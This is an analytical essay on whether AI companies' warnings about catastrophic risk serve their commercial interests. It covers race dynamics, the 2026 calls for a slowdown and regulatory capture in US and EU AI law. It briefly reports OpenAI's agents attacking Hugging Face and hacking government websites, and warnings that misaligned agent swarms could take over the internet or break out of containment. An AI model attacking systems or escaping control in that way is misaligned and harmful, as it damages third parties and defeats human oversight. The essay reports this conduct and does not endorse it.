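The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways for a sponsor to influence a study, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis and the selective reporting of favorable results. None of these requires anyone to invent data. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which could account for some of the difference.

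Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, had earlier found a much larger effect in research on tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined reviews published from 1980 to 1995. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, there were 106 of these reviews, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them.

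That figure is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which makes the difference look larger than a ratio of probabilities would. If nine out of ten industry-linked reviews and one out of ten others had called passive smoking harmless, the odds ratio would be 81, although the first group would be only nine times as likely to say so. The gap is still very large. Anyone who counted the reviews without checking who wrote them would have thought the science less settled than it was.

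Neither study suggests believing the opposite of whatever an interested party says. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) recommends using reviews without such conflicts where possible, and otherwise reading the conclusions sceptically and checking the methods.

The tobacco research also documents an industry playing down harm, as industries with money at stake usually have. AI executives who say their technology could kill everyone are doing something unusual. They may be speaking against their interest, in which case they deserve more credence than a cigarette maker who says smoking is safe. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's explanation is that they have found a way to profit from exaggerating harm. The medical evidence can't settle this, because it shows only that people lean towards claims that profit them, and the disagreement is over whether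 these warnings do. It does fit the more familiar suspicion of people who lose money when the public takes a danger seriously, including some who dismiss the danger from AI.

The laboratories also sometimes play down the danger. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give Sam Altman as an example in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left this threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. This counts against the theory that he uses extinction to win favourable laws, because Congress would be the obvious place to mention it. But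 he signed the extinction statement that same year, so he did not always hide his fears.

### Should the public judge the argument or the speakers?

Soares and Yudkowsky think the discussion of motives is irrelevant. Executives may be trying to create hype or to look like the good guys, they write, but neither affects how a smart machine would behave. They accept that motives can help people decide how far to trust the executives, but say that people have to study the technology to find out about the machines.

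This is correct as far as it goes, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't stick to it. On the same page they mention a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, a "steady trickle of whistleblowers" and hundreds of nervous researchers. They add that people with no corporate incentives, themselves included, were warning about the danger years before the companies existed. These are appeals to testimony, so readers have reason to ask about the witnesses. The early warnings are good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell products, but they don't rule out other motives, such as the wish for donations that Eray Özkural attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

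Critics can reply that most people must judge warnings by who gives them. A voter can't inspect an unreleased model or tell whether a proposed safety technique would still work on a much more capable system. If she must take someone's word, she would be foolish to ignore who profits from her belief. Similarly, a patient can't rerun a drug trial but can find out who paid for it.

The reply is strongest when only the companies have the facts. When a laboratory reports that its model behaved alarmingly in a private test, outsiders have to rely on its honesty, so they have reason to ask for independent access. The reply is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim could contradict a false account, and weaker still for the general argument about goals and power, which doesn't depend on secret data. Readers can follow Thorstad's objection to that argument without knowing how to train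 a neural network.

Even Andrew Ng doesn't think motives should decide the matter. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists reasons someone might exaggerate the danger, from attracting investors to selling help with new regulations. He also suspects that people who get attention for mild warnings gradually make stronger ones. But he admits that it's hard to guess what drives any particular person, and says that arguments about substance matter most in the end. He also discloses his own strong sympathy for open source. A voter who can't check the argument that AI is dangerous probably can't check Ng's argument that it isn't, so if she has to rely on judging the speakers, that includes Ng.

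## Have AI laboratories used talk of danger against one another?

AI laboratories have used talk of danger against one another since at least 2015, though mostly to recruit engineers and to justify founding new laboratories. The best evidence is the private emails of OpenAI's founders. OpenAI published some of them in 2024 in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and many more became public through the court case.

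On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", a line highlighted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Google already owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis ran. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world while the staff earned something like start-up pay. OpenAI launched that December.

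Altman's email is weak evidence of what he believed, since he was trying to interest Musk, a rich man whose fear of AI was public. Musk's own messages are better evidence of what Musk believed. In February 2016, in an exchange about salaries, he told OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. In December 2018, after he had left OpenAI, he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis", according to the court exhibits listed in The Tech Emails Files. In another exhibit, Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, tells Musk that he shares Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". These men feared who would control the machines at least as much as they feared the machines themselves. An inescapable tyranny does count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition,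 but it is very easy to fear that a competitor will create one.

The founders also knew that a noble mission helps with hiring. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, which he called "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". Musk said the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and reported that the staff were cheerfully saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A month later Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right policy for now "for recruitment purposes".

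A June 2015 email from Altman to Musk comes close to what critics suspect. Altman wrote that he would hold back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He was thinking about how the timing of a warning would look. But he had also promised that the laboratory would support all regulation, and he doesn't explain in the email what he hoped to gain by waiting.

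### From OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and worried that companies in a race would neglect safety. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. According to an April 2026 New Yorker account quoted in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Hedley proposed to the executives a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

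This is Hedley's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, and he belonged to the faction that lost. But if he remembers correctly, his account counts against the theory that the companies invented the danger to get ahead. Brockman seems to have regarded the danger as a distraction from competing, and evidently didn't consider that a coalition to prevent catastrophe might restrain Google.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Before leaving, he had written memos about Altman, as had Sutskever, who later started a company too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Those complaints were about honesty, but Anthropic's founders concluded, as Altman had about Google, that someone more trustworthy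 should be building the same thing.

Musk's case looks more suspicious. In March 2023 he called for a six-month pause in training, and in the same year he founded xAI. Fortune (2023) noted that by November he was offering Grok, a rival to ChatGPT. A newcomer gains from any pause that holds back the leaders while it hires people and buys chips. However, his emails to Brockman show that he was frightened seven years before he had a chatbot to sell, and the laboratories didn't pause, so he gained no time. Either fear or rivalry could explain why he called for the pause, and he may well have felt both.

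Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that its leaders had "stolen a charity" by adding a for-profit arm. OpenAI's founders questioned his motive in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, writing that Musk had told them they would fail, "started a competitor, and then sued us". They added that he had wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla and had pressed them to raise billions of dollars a year.

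The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury found after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict. The exhibits included Brockman's diaries, as well as texts in which Musk discussed buying OpenAI together with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury didn't rule on Musk's motives. It also never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk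 complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

### Why fear can be a reason to race

Anthropic has stated its reasoning openly. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have laboratories focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The argument needs four premises:

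1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not this company does.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. This company is more careful than its rivals.
4. Its entry won't make the race so much faster or more reckless that the benefit disappears.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last two matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 20%. But competition may lead both companies to cut their testing short. If that adds ten percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk returns to 30%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

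Now suppose the two companies are equally careful, with a 20% risk each if they work alone, but each wrongly thinks that its own risk is 10% and its rival's is 30%. Both join the race to reduce the danger. The race adds its ten points, so the risk rises from 20% to 30%, even though neither company has lied.

Any company that believes it is the careful one can use the argument. Altman applied it to Google, and the founders of Anthropic could apply it to Altman. It also justifies what an ambitious founder would want to do anyway, such as raising a lot of money, hiring the best people and staying ahead, so it is hard to tell from a company's growth whether it is acting from fear or ambition. A better test is what the company does when caution would mean losing its lead.

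Amodei says Anthropic has passed this test. He says the company is trying to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that rivals copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He notes that a company could promote better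 practices while in second place in the race towards superintelligence.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. The idea became a public quarrel on 12 September, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that he had been sceptical of the 2023 pause because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. He now thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. In *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sharma (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that an extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

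Amodei's plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow at once. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress. The last step would be to seek agreements with China.

Amodei's competitors endorsed his essay within two days, but each preferred his own version of what it proposed. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed about the evaluators and saw no need to wait for new laws. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that rivals review one another's models before release. That would let xAI see Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before they went on sale, though Anthropic and OpenAI would see Grok early too. Hassabis said the direction was right and mentioned his standards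 body.

Smaller firms were more critical. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported outside evaluations but opposed limits negotiated by the leading laboratories, because "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective" (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026).

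Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the accusation most bluntly. Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, takes its headline from his remark about the AI leaders. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Huang said that the laboratories stressed security problems because they were about to sell security products. After the essay, he told CBS that the companies wanted to escape liability: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" (Financial Express, *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*).

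The second theory is partly right. Amodei did ask for relief from one existing law, the antitrust law that stops competitors from agreeing to limit production. But his second essay, published on 30 November, contradicts Huang on liability. Amodei wrote that AI regulation should not weaken companies' liability for harm and that obeying new rules should not shield them from it.

Huang has chip sales to protect, and several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's essay. Nvidia also put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in March, so it partly owns one of the companies he was criticising. His position has also hardened. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that in August he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was putting the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and he told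 CBS that the United States should go "as fast as we can", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. By the standard he applies to Amodei, his own position would be suspicious as well.

### Who gains if everyone slows down

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but argues that his company's lead is a reason not to let him set the pace. The suspicion is natural, since the leading company has the most to gain if everyone stops. But laboratories could slow down in several ways, with different effects.

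- **A common speed limit** helps the leader. A laboratory that is three months behind at full speed will be six months behind if everyone works at half speed, and the leader can go on selling the better product in the meantime.
- **Checkpoints** tied to what a model can do tend to help those behind. In September Amodei proposed that a model able to break out of ordinary containment should need certification before further progress, as CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* explains. The leader arrives at the checkpoint first and has to wait while the others catch up.
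- **A waiting period** for new models also weighs most on whoever is ahead. Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on its successors for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90. He says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead.
- **A delay by one company** benefits its rivals. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

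Amodei has proposed or adopted all four, so his plan isn't simply a scheme to keep the labs in their current order. The six-week delay is the best evidence of sincerity, because it sets Anthropic back whether or not anyone follows. The setback is still modest, since smaller research projects continued in the meantime, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, and the announcement came 11 days after the company sold its shares to the public.

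The rivals' support is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Musk and Hassabis should have opposed a slowdown if it mainly protected Anthropic. They may have been frightened too, or they may have expected nothing to happen, in which case agreeing would not have hurt them. The investor Gene Munster compared the likely slowdown to driving at 195 miles per hour instead of 200.

Such agreements may violate antitrust law whatever the motives behind them. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked the government for a waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits. Without one, a court might regard a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, which would be illegal in itself, according to Lawfare. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that leaves less room for favouritism. When a model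 fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have met safety thresholds fixed in advance. Because a test result triggers the pause, the leading companies would have less freedom to time it to suit themselves, though they could still try to influence the design of the test.

Chinese laboratories would clearly lose under Amodei's plan. He wants American laboratories to slow down while the United States uses export controls on chips to stay ahead of China. He would also crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express discusses a tension in this plan, using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper thinks Amodei assumes he is in one of the model's four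 outcomes, in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the model, this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting off the laggard's chips doesn't achieve that. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the export controls are aimed at Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Altman made the same argument in 2015, about Google rather than China.

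### Do Anthropic's alarms follow its rivals' announcements?

An opinion column in Breitbart claims that they do. A post republished as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) passes on the same suspicion about November, when Amodei asked for limits on AI that improves itself soon after Google had released a strong new model. The main dates of 2026 are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
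| 26 January | Amodei publishes a 38-page essay warning of civilisation-level damage |
| March | OpenAI closes a $122 billion funding round |
| June | Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential", about politics failing to keep up with AI |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 26 August | The evaluation group METR reports on the attack |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-6 Astra |
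| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay on pacing and announces the training delay |

The September essay came nine days after a rival's release, and the November essay came twelve days after another. But the September essay also followed METR's report and Coxon's resignation, and Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for writing it. OpenAI's huge funding round in March would have been a good moment to draw attention away from a competitor, but the next essay on the list came about three months later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had a copy of the January essay before publication. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement", but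 that criticism is about its content, not about what a competitor had just done.

Rivals make announcements so often that some of these matches are bound to happen by chance. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If, for illustration, Anthropic's competitors made 30 notable announcements a year at random times, about two days in three would fall within two weeks after one of them. Four essays timed without regard to the announcements would then all fall within two weeks after one about a fifth of the time.

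For a fair test, someone who hasn't seen the dates would first define "alarm" and "announcement". The test would include every example of each, including announcements that no alarm followed, and the maximum gap between the two would be set in advance. The tester could then shuffle the dates many times to see how often chance produces an equally good match, and do the same for OpenAI and Google to see whether Anthropic is unusual. The comparison would also have to include safety incidents.

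Even a real pattern wouldn't settle the motive, because a frightened person would also have reason to speak up when a rival has a powerful new model. Drafts and internal messages from Anthropic would be better evidence than publication dates, since they could show when work on each essay began and how its author hoped it would affect competitors.

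## Do the warnings bring rules that shut out competitors?

The warnings have helped to produce a few laws, but these mostly bind the largest AI companies, and some of those companies lobbied against them. This counts against the accusation Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made in 2023, that large laboratories were spreading fear to get rules that would hurt smaller and open-source rivals. The accusation still deserves consideration, because economists explained decades ago how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs.

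### How a rule can hurt rivals

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He explained that an industry might prefer rules to cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while limits on entry let the existing firms keep the gains. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

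Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. His own figures on trucks suggest that other interests mattered too. States allowed heavier trucks where they threatened railways less, but also where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better.

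A company can gain from a rule without driving anyone out of business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than the rule adds to its own average cost. For small changes, and if the dominant firm keeps its output steady, the arithmetic works like this:

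rise in price = added cost per unit for the small firms × (S × E) ÷ (S × E + D)

S is the small firms' share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, the small firms expand output by E% and customers cut their purchases by D%. Suppose the small firms have 40% of the market, E is 2 and D is 1. Then each dollar that the rule adds to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about 44 cents, and the dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs involves no initial losses. Salop and Scheffman add that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

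Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the older theory was mostly about costs that grow with output. Complying with an AI safety law is largely a fixed cost, because a developer needs one safety plan per model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose the tests, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. Lawmakers can spare the smaller company by exempting small firms, for example those with revenue under $500 million.

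| Company (invented figures) | Annual revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | nothing |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption protects start-ups but not challengers large enough to threaten the leader. It fits Stigler's view that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. So an exemption for small firms doesn't prove that a law is harmless to competition.

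Rules that require developers to be able to shut a model down, or that make them liable for its misuse, would be especially hard on publishers of open models, who can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A revenue threshold would exempt a small publisher from such rules, but not Meta. A threshold based on training cost might not exempt a small company that had spent nearly all its money on one large model.

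### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how people who sincerely believe in a rule end up supporting it alongside people who profit from it. In the 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked them because they could sell alcohol without competition for a day.

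In the AI version, the Baptists are researchers who fear extinction, and the bootleggers are companies that would gain from a costly safety law. Such an alliance is not evidence that the researchers are wrong about extinction. A worthwhile rule can also harm competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large companies can prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close.

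AI regulation seems vulnerable to capture by the companies it covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that encourage capture: the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials ask companies for advice because the companies know more. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It still opposes a central government regulator, partly because lawyers, universities, health-care companies and others whose incomes AI threatens would also try to influence the regulator.

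If the bootlegger theory is right about AI, the large laboratories should be lobbying for strict laws. The best way to check is to look at whether they supported or opposed such laws.

### Who lobbied for what

In May 2023 Sam Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. Such licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, and Altman's proposal is the best single piece of evidence for Ng's accusation. About a month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. Congress never created the agency, but the AI Act became law.

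The AI Act places some duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the largest, which it defines mainly by the amount of computation used in training. It exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they are in the largest class. OpenAI, a leading laboratory, and Mistral, a small French challenger that publishes open models, both lobbied for lighter rules.

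California's SB 1047 is a better test because it was about catastrophic harm. It would have applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million, or to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

California's SB 1047 drew support from people who had warned about AI risks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Most of the companies that might have been expected to back the bill for commercial advantage did not. OpenAI and Meta opposed it or raised concerns about it, as did several industry associations, while Microsoft and Anthropic asked for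 substantial amendments. After Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who also had a commercial interest in large models, was the clearest supporter among the chief executives.

Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. This put the people who had accused large laboratories of wanting such laws on the same side as OpenAI. Their worry about open models had some basis, and Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers complained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his reason was nearly the opposite of Ng's complaint. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security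 about smaller ones.

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements instead.

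New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought the two laws closer together, and it takes effect in January 2027. By the time she signed it, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported it, while asking for a national law. OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have preferred another mild law like California's to something new.

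### Is Anthropic a bootlegger?

Anthropic fits the theory better than its competitors do. It has published a safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring companies to publish one costs it very little, while a rival that has neglected safety planning must spend more to comply. Anthropic doesn't publish open versions of its models, so rules that burden open publishers don't affect it. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, such rules raise other companies' costs more than its own.

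However, a company that sincerely wanted safeguards would also adopt them early and then support a law requiring everyone else to do the same. The amounts are small, too. Spending $10 million a year makes no difference to OpenAI or Google, the rivals Anthropic most needs to beat, and the start-ups to which it would matter are exempt.

The companies and their investors also fund opposing sides in elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman back Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Some of the industry's richest members are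 therefore paying to defeat people who write safety laws, which they would not do if the whole industry had agreed to use those laws to keep out newcomers.

According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. It's hard to tell from that alone whether OpenAI wanted stricter or milder rules, because that depends on how strict the national law would be and whether it would override state laws. It could go well beyond California's law or replace it with a weaker one. Either way, a company that sells in every state would save money by following a single standard.

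Anthropic drafted its own bill, which, according to a hostile column in Zeteo, would have regulators block a model's release if the expected harm exceeded 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The column unfairly treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal, and SB 53 already uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk.

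A power to block releases is a more serious worry, and it is much closer to Altman's licence than to anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would first restrict whichever developer has the most capable model, often Anthropic. But a regulator might let a company sell a dangerous model through a supervised service and still forbid anyone to publish it for download, so open publishers have more to fear from this power than from a duty to disclose safety plans.

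### Who examines the laboratories?

Other critics worry that the companies will replace law with arrangements they control. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls and an outside auditor. President Trump described this as a way for the companies to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

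The US government already has an agency that can test advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and developers submit models to it voluntarily. In the September Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried, the agency's former head, Conrad Stosz, said the companies weren't asking for more oversight from it but were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators. He also found it unclear what Amodei and Altman meant by evaluators working inside a laboratory, and whether those evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent.

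Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluation firm that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he might gain if laboratories needed more outside testing. But his remark favours the government agency he used to run, and that agency could take work from firms like his.

His concern makes sense because an evaluator that needs a laboratory's permission to see its models has a reason not to offend the laboratory. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon collapsed. AI companies have even more room to choose, because picking an evaluator may also mean picking the test. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing the safety of AI systems.

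Still, evaluators with ties to the laboratories have embarrassed them. Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. METR, which Amodei has suggested as a possible examiner of Anthropic, published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies also have a reasonable excuse for not waiting for the government. OpenAI's representatives said that laboratories need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them, and Trump had shown little interest in doing so. The real test of the companies' sincerity would be whether they supported a proposal in Congress to let the federal agency examine any model it chose.

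### Strict rules or weak ones

Most people who study AI policy seem to worry about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about what industry capture of American AI policy would look like. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In most interviews, they feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and rules that put the burden on businesses that use a model instead of on its developer. One expert described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the amount of computation at which a model counts as advanced and by widening the open-source exemption.

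Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying for a good law doesn't count. Most of the experts they interviewed didn't think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. The researchers interviewed them in early 2024, before any of the American laws described here existed, and found some of them through personal referrals. The study records informed opinion, so it can't show how often capture happens.

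The interviews offer some support for the idea that warnings could be useful to a company. The most common channel of influence was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials pay attention to. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. An executive who gets legislators talking about superintelligence has set part of their agenda, whether or not he meant to. But more evidence would be needed to show that legislators then treated his company more leniently.

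A company might seek rules that hurt its rivals, weaken the rules that bind it, or offer promises in place of law. The evidence is strongest that companies have tried to weaken rules. OpenAI did so in Brussels and Sacramento, Meta did so in Sacramento, and investors have set aside large sums to continue the effort. Companies have also offered promises in place of law, most obviously in the White House accord, though the government has hardly pressed them for more. The evidence that they use warnings to shut out rivals is the weakest, consisting mainly of a licensing plan that Congress ignored, Anthropic's support for laws that its main competitors can easily afford to follow, and a draft bill that would matter more if it passed. Overall, the evidence gives some support to Nicolas Kayser-Bril's view that the industry wants to escape regulation, and very little to Ng's view.

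The visible record may be misleading, because much lobbying happens in private, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known about its European efforts without the documents. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. A large company may also oppose a bill because it dislikes the expense, even if the bill would have hurt its smaller rivals more.

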